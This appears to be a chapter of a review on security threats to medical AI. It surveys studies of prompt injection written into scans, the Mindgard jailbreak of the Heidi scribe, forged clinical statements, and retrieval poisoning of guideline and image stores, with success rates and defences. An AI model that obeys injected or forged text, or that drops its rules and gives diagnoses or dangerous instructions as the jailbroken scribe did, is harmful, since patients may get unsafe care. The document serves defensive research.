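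Vision-language models can read images as well as text. They usually convert an image into entries in the same sequence as the text, so words printed on a scan can act as instructions. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such words could make a model overlook cancer.

The researchers used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. Nine were CT, MRI or ultrasound images of the liver, and the others were skin photographs, endoscopy images and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe an image and fill in a short template. The injected instruction told the model to report that the organ looked healthy. The researchers put this instruction in the text of the request, in the image, or in another image shown just before it. When the instruction was in an image, they tried large letters, tiny letters,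 and letters that barely stood out from the background.

A physician checked whether each answer missed the cancer. If a model reported no disease but added that it was ignoring the disease as instructed, the physician did not count the answer as harmful, since a reader would notice the manipulation. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer.

| Model | Unaltered request | With injected instruction |
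|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the difference between the two columns, which removes the models' ordinary errors. For GPT-4o it was 89% − 22% = 67%. The abstract reports 594 attacks, but the numbers for the four models add up to 509, so the size of the experiment is unclear. Even without an attack, all four models missed too many obvious cancers to be safe for this kind of work. Because every image showed a cancer, the experiment couldn't test whether an injected instruction would make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

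Faint or tiny letters worked about as well as large, clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, faint letters lowered the share of missed cancers from 58% to 33%. The faint letters were dark grey on near-black, differing by about 7% of the full brightness range. The researchers judged that people would not readily notice them, but did not report testing this with radiologists. In the retinal experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, noise of about the same strength as the letters was visible when it covered a whole image, but a few dark words on the black background of a CT scan are easier to miss.

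The next table applies the four questions from the imaging section to these attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access and skill | Success | Patients reached by one alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint computed change to an image | Most pixels of one image | Access to the image file, a similar classifier, programming | Wrong label | One |
| Instruction written on a scan | A small part of one image | Access to the image file, basic image editing | Model reports no cancer | One |
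| Instruction added to messages in transit | The patient's message | Control of software between patient and model, programming, some medical knowledge | Model recommends an unsafe treatment | Everyone who uses the compromised software |

The two image attacks differ most in the skill they require. To compute a faint change, the attacker needs a substitute for the target model, and Bortsova and colleagues found that the change often loses much of its effect if the substitute is too different from the target. Clusmann and colleagues needed no substitute, and the same plain sentence worked on models from three companies. An ordinary image classifier would not follow that sentence, because it isn't trained to follow written instructions.

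Both attacks require the attacker to edit the image before it reaches the model. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists, sometimes on an unprotected disc. The digital signatures that Levy and colleagues recommend would reveal words added after the scanner signed the image. They wouldn't help if the outside clinic's own software added the words before signing the image.

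### The Heidi test

In both experiments, someone other than the user altered what the model read. It is harder to say whether a clinician who manipulates their own software has exposed a security flaw. That question came up in 2026 over Heidi, an Australian AI scribe. According to the Otago Daily Times, 1,250 doctors and other frontline staff use it in New Zealand's emergency departments.

Mindgard, a company that sells security testing, tested the scribe on 3 February 2026. *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* reports that Mindgard's testers used only typed messages to make the scribe reveal its system prompt and then disregard it. The prompt told the model never to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. When the testers presented a fictional 58-year-old woman with diabetes, tiredness and indigestion, the scribe refused to diagnose her before the jailbreak but offered a diagnosis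 afterwards. It also produced instructions for stealing a patient's identity, making methamphetamine and poisoning someone.

Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, told the Otago Daily Times that this was "a known property of large language models, not a vulnerability in Heidi's product". He argued that users had to deliberately manipulate their own session and then choose to act on the answer, as they could with any general chatbot. He also said the company had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard contacted it. Health New Zealand called it a minor issue that did not put patient information at risk. Mindgard confirmed on 1 March that the original attack no longer worked.

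Heidi has a good case that this was not an attack on patients or other users. Mindgard's testers used their own accounts and typed their commands directly, and their report doesn't describe access to anyone else's data. The test did not show that a patient could change the doctor's note by saying something during the consultation, which would have been much more serious.

The test showed that the rule against giving diagnoses depended on an instruction that a user could override. Mindgard argues that this matters because doctors may trust a scribe that their hospital has approved more than a general chatbot, and because the scribe already has the patient's details. Some GPs in Derksen and colleagues' survey already used scribes for clinical decisions, and nothing in the survey suggests that they needed a jailbreak to do so.

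The argument that patients could not be harmed also weakens as scribes gain the ability to act. In Computer Weekly's *Aussie AI health-tech Heidi aims to cure clinical burnout*, Heidi co-founder Yu Liu describes a future version that could check a dose, open the doctor's prescribing software and enter the medicines for the doctor to confirm. If someone could override its instructions through a referral letter, it might draft a dangerous prescription.

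Australia's medical regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), was already reviewing AI scribes when Mindgard ran its test. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that in August the agency announced action against companies whose scribes worked as medical devices without approval. A TGA official also said the review had found a lack of controls for foreseeable risks.

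The TGA published the outcome in October. It examined 12 widely used scribes, including Heidi, and concluded that eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). The TGA found that two probably were not medical devices and that it needed more information about the other two. It did not say which products were in which group. A health department spokesperson had earlier told newsGP, an Australian news site for GPs, that the TGA does not comment on reviews of individual products.

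The review therefore doesn't settle the dispute over Heidi, and it was mainly about what scribes are built to do. But the agency's guidance does address part of Mindgard's argument. The TGA advises that a general disclaimer, such as saying a product is not for diagnosis, does not stop a scribe from being a medical device if it has the features of one. It also expects developers to design products to reduce the risk of foreseeable misuse. After Mindgard's test, a developer would find it hard to argue that no one could foresee a clinician asking a scribe for a diagnosis.

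### Can developers fix the problem?

Clusmann and colleagues suggest that prompt injection is probably a fundamental problem of language models and will be hard to fix, because a model that follows an injected instruction is doing what developers trained it to do. The argument is that every token in the context can influence the answer, so no training can guarantee that a model will ignore every wording of a malicious instruction.

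This is a good reason not to expect the model alone to guarantee protection. Attacks may still come to succeed less often than they do now, and a successful injection doesn't have to lead to a dangerous action. Developers have three main ways to reduce the risk.

One defence is to train the model to give the system prompt priority over the user's message, and the user's message priority over any document. Developers can create training examples in which a letter contains a command and the correct answer ignores it. Clusmann and colleagues found an attack success rate of 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67% for GPT-4o, and they suggest that better training may explain the difference. They also found that adding a sentence reminding each model to behave ethically lowered the share of successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no significant effect on the other three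 models.

Ranking sources can't help much if the malicious text appears to come from a trusted source. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the injected instructions were part of the patient's own message, so a model that ranks the user above documents would still treat them as the user's. The same problem arises if an attacker gets a sentence into the system prompt.

Developers can also filter incoming text to detect injections before the model acts on them. Hauke and colleagues report that such filters catch 60% to 80% of attempts. If a filter catches 80% and an attacker sends ten letters, each with an independent chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. That letter may still fail to manipulate the model, but a filter alone is weak protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

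Other detectors examine the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. Hauke and colleagues cite one that missed 1.4% of injections and raised a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless texts. If those rates held for medical letters, and 10 of the 10,000 letters a hospital received in a month contained an injection, the detector would probably catch all ten but also flag about 50 harmless letters. A person would have to read about 60 letters that month, which seems manageable.

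The natural language autoencoder, which other researchers developed, describes these internal numbers in words. It uses two models that learn together. The first describes the numbers, and the second tries to reconstruct them from the description, which rewards the first for including useful information. In the clinical tests by Hauke and colleagues, another language model judges whether someone has manipulated the medical model. It reads either the description or the medical model's answer, but not the original letter.

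Hauke and colleagues tested this method on clinical tasks, using 50 hospital discharge letters and Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. In one attack, they instructed the model to leave diseases out of its summary, and in another, to recommend nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. They either hid each command in text that imitated hospital guidance or used control tokens, the special markers that separate parts of the context. The table shows how many of the 50 attacks the judge detected.

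| Attack | Noticed from the internal description | Noticed from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omit diseases, imitation guidance | 49 | 2 |
| Omit diseases, control tokens | 45 | 1 |
| Recommend nifedipine, imitation guidance | 39 | 12 |
| Recommend nifedipine, control tokens | 7 | 0 |

When the letters contained no attack, the judge raised a false alarm on at most 2 of 50. The method worked very well against omissions but poorly against the control-token attack that promoted nifedipine. That was also the most effective version of the drug attack, since the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 cases. The same attack was no easier to detect on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, where the judge flagged 6 of 50 attacked cases and 6 of 50 harmless ones.

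These results also raise doubts about clinicians' review as a defence. Two doctors read 234 of Gemma's answers, some manipulated and some not, and flagged almost none of the answers that left out diseases. A summary with a missing disease can look like the summary of a healthier patient. Like the judge, the doctors did not see the original letter, so a doctor who knew the patient might do better. But hospitals use these tools partly so that doctors don't have to read every letter in full.

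The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a hospital could use it with an open model on its own computers, but not with a commercial model that it can only send questions to. For a commercial model, the hospital would have to rely on the developer to run the check.

A third approach is to isolate untrusted text from the parts of the agent that can act. The weakest version puts the letter between markers and tells the model not to follow anything inside them. This still depends on the model following that instruction, so it is another form of ranking sources. Adding a second model as a supervisor is not necessarily safer if it reads the same text. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first answer, but this did not reliably stop the attack.

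A stronger version limits what can happen even if the model follows the attacker's instruction. In the warfarin case, one model could read the referral letter but have no tools. It would fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the antibiotic's name, dose and length of treatment. Ordinary software would check that each entry was a known medicine or a plausible number, and a second model with tools would see only the completed form. An instruction in the letter to email the patient's record to somebody could not work, however it was worded, because the model reading it could not send email and the form would have no field for the request.

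This protection also blocks useful information. Doctors write letters in free text because patients' circumstances don't always fit a form, and the second model would never see the outside doctor's remark that the patient often forgets her tablets. A field for general remarks would let that remark through, but it would also let through the attacker's sentences. Hauke and colleagues report that protections built into the surrounding system stop up to 95% of known attack patterns but leave substantial gaps against new ones, so designs in use are evidently less strict than this example.

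Even the strict design doesn't ensure that the entries on the form are true, because it only limits what the agent can do. An injected sentence could make the first model enter the wrong antibiotic, and the software would accept it as long as it was a real medicine. The attacker might not need a command, because a letter that named the wrong antibiotic would produce the same form.

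## False clinical statements that contain no instruction

A false clinical statement is an untrue claim that an attacker inserts into the material an agent reads, without giving the model a command. In the warfarin case, the employee of the outside clinic could write in the referral letter that the patient's INR was 1.4 last week, although nobody measured it. The employee could also write that specialists consider the antibiotic safe with warfarin, although they don't. Software that looks for hidden commands would find nothing in either sentence, because referral letters normally contain this kind of information.

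The invented INR is a false finding, and the claim about the antibiotic is a false judgment. Findings are what someone reported, observed or measured, such as symptoms and test results. Judgments are conclusions drawn from findings, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A reader who knows enough medicine can often tell that a judgment is wrong, but can't work out the patient's real INR from medical knowledge alone.

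### One forged letter and two readers

It isn't obvious whether a false clinical statement that contains no instruction is an attack on the model or on the patient's record. For example, the hospital doctor and the agent might read the same forged letter separately and each decide what to do.

Doctors usually aim for an INR between 2 and 3 in a patient like this one. If her true INR is 3.6 and the letter gives 1.4, the doctor and the agent could both reason correctly from the false value and conclude that she needs more warfarin, when she is already at higher risk of bleeding. This is an attack on the record, and it would have worked just as well on paper notes. Calling the laboratory to check her INR would prevent the error, but using a better model wouldn't.

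If the letter instead claims that an expert panel found no interaction between the antibiotic and warfarin, the agent might repeat the claim while the doctor, who learned about the interaction in medical school, ignores it. This attack exploits a weakness in the model, which developers can try to fix.

The letter might also mislead the doctor but not the agent. Suppose it reports an INR of 1.4, but the hospital's own laboratory measured 3.6 on the same day. If the doctor is in a hurry and reads only the letter, the agent protects the patient by fetching both results and pointing out the conflict.

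In practice, the doctor often reads the agent's summary instead of the letter. A doctor who would have rejected the claim about the expert panel may see only a recommendation for the antibiotic, with no sign of where it came from. An attack that works only on the model can therefore still affect the patient's treatment, even when the doctor is competent.

### Invented tests and diseases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested whether models would notice details that could not be true. They created 300 short, physician-validated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They gave the cases to six models under three settings, collecting 5,400 answers. They counted an answer as a failure if the model elaborated on the invented detail,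 for example by explaining a disease that doesn't exist.

The failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%. A warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. The 50% to 82% range evidently excludes answers given with the warning, since 23% is below it. The warning was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution.

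A doctor who had never heard of a disease would probably look it up, so this is mostly a weakness of the models. But the failure rate doesn't measure harm, because a model could explain an imaginary test and still recommend the right treatment. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, similarly object that such rates count an invented citation the same as an invented treatment protocol, although the two would lead a clinician to do very different things.

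*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of similar tests, classifies the experiment as unlike real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. That criticism is reasonable if the aim is to predict ordinary errors, but attackers do misrepresent things intentionally. The experiment's bigger weakness as a security test is that an attacker who wants to change a patient's treatment has little reason to invent a disease when they could name a real one.

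A larger study by Omar's team, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, came closer to a realistic attack. The researchers added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. The team also tested health myths from Reddit. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than in social media posts. Mount Sinai reports that the study used nine models and more than a million prompts, while Reuters reports 20 models.

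### One false sentence in an exam question

The most detailed measurements come from the benchmark in *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which draws on multiple-choice medical questions from five existing datasets. A language model kept the 10,932 questions for which it could write a plausible false argument for every wrong option without changing the correct answer. It then wrote one sentence for each option, true for the correct option and false for the others. In the main test, the model under attack saw the question with a single false sentence supporting one wrong option.

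Zhou and colleagues first gave each model the unaltered question. They counted an attack only if the model had answered correctly before and answered incorrectly with the false sentence:

ASR = (correct answers that became incorrect) ÷ (answers that were correct without the attack)

Across 11 configurations of seven models, the average attack success rate was 51.5%, excluding questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Most of the affected answers changed to the option that the false sentence supported.

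Models with higher accuracy on unaltered questions were not reliably more resistant to the attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 83.5%, but the attack changed 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3%, and the attack changed 36.1% of its correct answers. Longer reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more resistant, but it raised the attack success rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%.

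Success rates varied widely with the wording. False sentences that cited an authority, such as a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital protocol, succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% for plain statements with no source and 18.5% for statements framed as the patient's own belief. Invented exceptions, such as a fake reason not to give a drug, succeeded 64.1% of the time, and irrelevant details succeeded 20.9% of the time.

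The experiment varied the writing style of the false sentences but not how they reached the model, so it doesn't show that patients' messages are safe. A patient who can only send portal messages could still paste in a paragraph that looks like a hospital protocol. An agent might resist this if its software labelled the paragraph as coming from a patient, but MedMisBench doesn't test that.

Deferring to an authority is also often right. A doctor who reads that the hospital's protocol forbids a drug has a good reason not to prescribe it, even if a textbook recommends it. To find out how many of the attacks were fair tests, a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 altered questions. They judged that the original answer was clearly still the best in 75 and that the added sentence was clearly false in 65.

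The falsehood was unclear to the reviewers in 24 of 89 questions, even though they could see the correct answer and the type of falsehood. It would probably also have been unclear to many doctors who read the sentence in an ordinary letter, so some of these attacks may have fooled both readers in the thought experiment. The review can't show how many, because no clinicians answered the altered questions without help.

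The panel also rated the models' answers to the same questions. Of the 89 answers, 34 (38.2%) were wrong, relied on the false sentence and could have caused serious harm. That figure probably overstates the danger of an average attack, because 75 of the 89 answers (84%) were wrong, whereas the same three model configurations got about 57% of the attacked questions wrong in the full benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways to help the models. When the model was given the sentences for all the options, including the true one, the attack success rate fell to 18.7%. This is encouraging for hospitals, where other parts of the record may contradict a forged sentence. A warning that the added text might be false lowered the rate by 10 to 14 percentage points on three models, but the rate remained between 28.5% and 57.4%.

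They also let two models search the web on the 93 questions from the hardest dataset. The attack changed 22 of the 27 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro got right without search, and 5 of the 31 it got right with search. The improvement is large, but it rests on very few questions, and the smaller Flash-Lite model still lost 11 of 27 correct answers with search.

### Several agents reading the same record

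Some researchers build medical systems in which several agents discuss a case before giving a joint answer. One agent could plausibly notice a false statement that another missed. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested this idea in *The Model Knows Better*.

They used two such systems. MDAgents first rates how complex a case is, then assigns it to one agent or to a team. MedAgents gives agents the roles of different specialists. Each agent analyses the case, then the group votes on a joint report and revises it until all agree. The researchers ran MDAgents on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and compared it with each model answering alone. They ran MedAgents on Qwen.

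The cases were 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong option at random and added one passage at the end of the patient's record that argued for it. They tried eight kinds of passage on every question. Two gave the model a command, which makes them prompt injections in the sense of the previous section. The other six only tried to persuade it:

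- a smooth transition from the case to the wrong answer
- an invented publication
- a supposed consensus of experts
- an imitation of a hospital software alert
- the opinion of a supposed specialist
- a claim that the wrong answer follows logically

In one case, MDAgents recommended zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent HIV infection, for a newborn exposed to the virus. After the researchers added a note claiming an expert consensus, MDAgents recommended reassuring the family instead.

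Like Zhou and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues count only questions that the system answered correctly without the attack, and an attack succeeds only if the answer changes to the chosen wrong option. The last column below averages their results for the six passages without a command.

| System | Model | All eight attacks | Six attacks without a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Qwen | 28.7% | 24% |
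| MDAgents | Qwen | 26.8% | 25% |
| MedAgents | Qwen | 21.7% | 18% |
| Single model | Llama | 52.2% | 37% |
| MDAgents | Llama | 60.9% | 48% |

Discussion helped a little in MedAgents, made almost no difference in MDAgents with Qwen, and made things worse in MDAgents with Llama. Commands succeeded against Llama almost every time, which explains much of the gap between the two models. But passages without a command also succeeded often enough to be a serious problem in every system.

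Discussion fails because the agents all read the same forged passage. Suppose five agents each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least three are wrong is about 6%, so a majority vote is much more reliable than one agent. If one passage misleads all five 20% of the time, the vote is also wrong 20% of the time. When an attack persuades each agent more than half the time, voting makes the wrong answer more likely.

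Something similar happened in MDAgents with Llama. Most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and in almost two thirds with one. Under attack, the wrong answer was nearly always the one the attacker wanted.

Existing defences against prompt injection mainly stopped the passages that contained commands. With the best of these defences, the expert-consensus note still succeeded against MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

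### Why a model rejects a claim it has just followed

For the records in which an attack had succeeded, Sakib and colleagues then asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the added passage. Qwen and Llama each rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these records. In most of these records, then, the attack succeeded even though the model had enough medical knowledge to resist it.

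The difference probably comes from the task. When a model answers a question about a patient, it treats the whole record as evidence, including the forged passage. In the separate check, it has to assess that passage against other evidence. The check's instructions also tell the model to ignore who supposedly made the claim, which removes the appeal to authority that worked so well in MedMisBench.

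One test supports this explanation. The expert-consensus note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases when the model could check the passage against the whole record, including the passage itself, but in only about 10% when the evidence contained just the findings.

### A defence that checks judgments against findings

Sakib and colleagues turned this check into a defence that requires no changes to the medical system and starts after the system has answered.

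Suppose the referral letter contains a true INR, a true recommendation to repeat the test within a week, and the false claim that experts consider the antibiotic safe with warfarin. The agent has recommended the antibiotic. A small language model labels each sentence as a finding or a judgment. The INR is a finding, and the other two sentences are judgments. A larger model then checks whether any judgment supports the agent's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the defence accepts the answer. Here the false claim supports the antibiotic, so the defence continues.

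The larger model then checks each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the agent's answer. It should accept the advice to repeat the test and reject the claim about the antibiotic. The software deletes the rejected sentence, and the agent answers again using the remaining text.

On MedQA, this lowered the attack success rate to between 4% and 7%, and accuracy on questions without an attack changed by less than one percentage point. The estimated cost is about $2 per 1,000 records. Most failures happened at the final check, where the model wrongly accepted 13% of the forged passages that reached that stage.

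The defence was less effective when the systems wrote free-text advice. Sakib and colleagues tested this on 582 cases from the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, in which a retrieved document contained an unsafe recommendation. Harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 154 to 82, although some of the 82 may be ordinary errors. Doctors rarely ask an agent to choose from four options, so the free-text test may better show how the defence would perform in a hospital.

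An attacker who knows about the defence can try to get around it, for example by wording a recommendation as if it were a finding. Three such attacks, tried on 100 MedQA cases, succeeded 3% to 14% of the time. In a stronger attack, another language model read the system's answer after each attempt and rewrote the passage up to five times. At least one version succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The employee of the outside clinic sends one letter and never sees the agent's answer, so they couldn't use this method unless they had a similar system to practise on.

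#### The cost of deleting true advice

A check that rejected every judgment would stop all of these attacks, but it would also remove true information. To measure how much true information the defence removes, Sakib and colleagues added notes that looked like the forged ones but supported the correct answer.

On MedQA, a true note raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%. With the defence, accuracy was only 93%, so the system lost more than half of the benefit. On harder questions from MedXpertQA, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but with the defence, accuracy was 52%.

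Under this defence, the model accepts a note only if it can confirm what the note says. It usually can't confirm advice on questions it would have answered incorrectly, which are the questions where it most needs help. A specialist's letter is valuable largely because it contains judgments the reader could not have made alone, and the defence is most likely to delete those judgments.

A hospital could reduce this loss by showing the doctor the rejected sentences instead of deleting them. The doctor would then know that the outside clinic considered the antibiotic safe and that the software rejected that claim. As another improvement, Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checking model access to trusted clinical sources.

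#### Falsified test results

The defence does not protect against falsified findings. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that someone has to check such values at their source. If the letter gives a false INR of 1.4, the software labels it as a finding and treats it as true. It could then reject a correct recommendation to lower the warfarin dose because the false INR contradicts it.

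The instructions for labelling sentences count past diagnoses, current medicines and completed treatments as findings, along with laboratory values. If an attacker falsely writes that the patient has a history of kidney failure, that statement therefore counts as evidence, even though a diagnosis is originally someone's judgment. The defence can't re-examine every old diagnosis, because the record often no longer contains the test results that supported it.

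Protection against false findings has to come from outside the letter. The agent could fetch the INR directly from the laboratory's system, the laboratory could digitally sign its results, or a doctor could repeat the test. These measures take time and money, but they work equally well whether a person or a model reads the letter.

### How a false statement differs from an altered image

When an attacker adds faint noise to a chest X-ray, a radiologist will usually still read it correctly, even if the classifier doesn't. The attack therefore works only on the model, and human review is a useful safeguard. The closest imaging equivalent of a false INR would be replacing the patient's X-ray with someone else's. The radiologist and the classifier could then both describe the image accurately but be wrong about the patient.

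| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access and skill | Whom it can fool | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint computed change | Most pixels of one image | Access to the image file, a similar classifier, programming | Usually only the model | A radiologist looking at the image |
| False judgment | One sentence in a record | Ability to write to the record, a little medical knowledge | Often the model, sometimes the doctor | A comparison with the findings and medical knowledge |
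| False finding | One sentence or number in a record | Ability to write to the record, enough medical knowledge to make it plausible | Both | The laboratory, a repeated test, or a conflict with the rest of the record |

A false finding also complicates testing because it changes which answer best fits the record. If the only INR available to an agent is a forged 1.4, a recommendation for more warfarin is wrong for the patient even though it fits the record. A fair test would need to include evidence that contradicts the forged number, such as a recent result from another laboratory or a note about unusual bruising, and measure how often the agent detects the conflict.

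## Manipulation of retrieved medical knowledge

Retrieval poisoning changes the general medical knowledge that an agent looks up, whereas the attacks in the previous section changed what it read about one patient. An attacker adds or alters documents in a store so that the model retrieves and uses them. In the warfarin case, the agent could recommend the antibiotic even if the referral letter were accurate, because someone had added a page to the guideline store listing the combination as safe. Another doctor who asked about the same two drugs might get the same advice for a different patient.

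### How a passage reaches the model

As the first section explained, retrieval software splits documents into passages and looks for those whose numbers are closest to the question's. In one of their tests, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used passages of 512 words that started every 256 words, so most sentences appeared in two of them. The list of numbers for a passage or a question is called its embedding, and the program that computes it is an encoder. The software compares embeddings using a similarity score. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score as:

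S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Q is the question, T is a passage, and f_Q and f_T are the encoders, which may be the same program. Sim measures how close two embeddings are, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software puts the k highest-scoring passages into the context.

Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the doctor's question about the antibiotic and warfarin has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Every embedding in this example has length 1, so the similarity between two embeddings is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

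| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Forged page that calls the combination safe | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| Genuine warning about the combination | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Warfarin and diet | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Antibiotic doses in kidney disease | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

With k = 2 and no forged page, the model receives the warning and the page about diet. When the forged page is added, it ranks first and displaces the page about diet, so the model receives both the claim that the combination is safe and the warning that it is dangerous. With k = 1, the model receives only the forged page.

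The score reflects whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether it is true. A claim that the combination is safe shares most of its words with a claim that it is dangerous, so the two would probably get similar embeddings. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the best candidates, but it also ranks them by relevance. Amirshahi's team used a collection of deliberately misleading health documents that, in earlier research, routinely outranked reliable ones in systems with a reranker.

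### Two conditions for a successful attack

Zou's team identified two conditions that a forged text must meet to make a model answer a question chosen by the attacker with a false answer the attacker has also chosen. The retrieval condition is that the text scores high enough for the software to select it. The generation condition is that the text, once in the context, makes the model give the false answer.

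These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would score very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive false passage might use different words from the question and rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

The test used general-knowledge questions, not medical ones. For each question, the attacker added five forged texts to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker could not read the store or query the retrieval software or the model. The size of the store gave little protection because a forged text only has to outrank the passages that resemble the question.

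*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when forged texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved passages. A hospital's guideline database may hold many correct passages about warfarin but only one about a rare disease, so rare diseases could be easier targets. Amirshahi and colleagues add that forged texts containing a copy of the question have a repetitive pattern that people and filters can spot. The attacker also has to know the question in advance, but doctors can word the same question in many ways.

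### From one question to a whole hospital

For a single question, the risk from a poisoned document is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(harm given retrieved)

These numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose doctors ask the hospital's agent 500 questions a year about warfarin and antibiotics. The software retrieves the forged page for 30% of them, and when it does, the agent makes a harmful recommendation 8% of the time. The risk per question is 0.30 × 0.08 = 2.4%, or about 12 harmful recommendations a year.

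Suppose the same false claim is in one patient's referral letter instead. The agent always fetches the letter, so P(retrieved) is 100% and the risk is 8%. The letter is more dangerous to that patient than the forged page, but the page causes about 150 times as many harmful recommendations over the year.

A hospital can halve the total by halving either probability, but the two are connected because the model's response depends on what else it retrieves. If a software change makes the system retrieve the genuine warning along with the forged page, P(retrieved) stays the same but P(harm given retrieved) may fall.

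### Getting a poisoned entry retrieved

*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024) examined retrieval from three text collections: about 126,000 documents from textbooks, 301,000 from the clinical reference StatPearls, and 2 million research abstracts from PubMed. The researchers tested whether three kinds of retrieval software, built for general, scientific and biomedical text, would return planted documents. They concluded that retrieval from medical collections is vulnerable to poisoning. Most of the planted material, such as invented personal details, was unrelated to treatment, so the experiment is stronger evidence about retrieval than about harm to patients.

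Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both retrieval and false content in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They attacked systems that store medical images paired with texts. Given a new patient's image, the system finds the most similar stored image and passes it and its paired text to the model.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which studied image-and-text stores outside medicine, included a test in which the attacker altered a stored image to resemble a particular query image. Yang's team assumed that the attacker would not know the queries. Chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings lie close together, and an attacker can target a typical image instead of a particular patient's. The researchers sorted a sample of the store, which they say an attacker could obtain by questioning the system, into 40 groups of similar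 images. For each group, they then used projected gradient descent, the method from the imaging section, to alter one image so that its embedding moved towards the group's centre.

GPT-5 rewrote the accompanying reports. Since models often correct obvious errors, the false reports stayed within the range of plausible medical disagreement. The changes made a finding sound milder or more serious, replaced a diagnosis with one that looks similar on the image, or replaced a recommendation for an immediate scan with one for a check after six months. The 40 poisoned pairs made up less than 1% of each store.

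The table shows some of GPT-5's results on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). The figures for the poisoned store are averages across two kinds of retrieval software.

| Test | No store | Clean store | Poisoned store | Only questions that retrieved a poisoned pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, multiple choice | 74.7 | 81.2 | 71.3 | 44.4 |
| Chest X-rays, yes or no | 61.3 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 50.0 |
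| Microscope images | 31.4 | 69.2 | 48.8 | 30.0 |

On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 did slightly worse with the poisoned store than with no store. If the model was as accurate on questions that retrieved a genuine pair as it was with the clean store, it received poisoned pairs for roughly a quarter of the multiple-choice questions and half of the microscope images. This is a rough estimate, because the questions that retrieved a poisoned pair may have been harder to begin with.

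The attack lowered performance by an average of 8.78% across all the models and tasks. The 97% reported in PoisonedRAG is not directly comparable, because it is a success rate rather than a drop in performance, and because the attacker in this experiment did not know the questions. When Yang and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the store to 8%, retrieval of poisoned pairs approached 100%.

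They describe the altered images as imperceptibly different from the originals. This is doubtful, because each pixel could change by up to 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range, and people could see noise of that strength in the retinal experiments by Bortsova and colleagues. But a person may never look at the stored images, so an attacker may not need to hide the changes very well.

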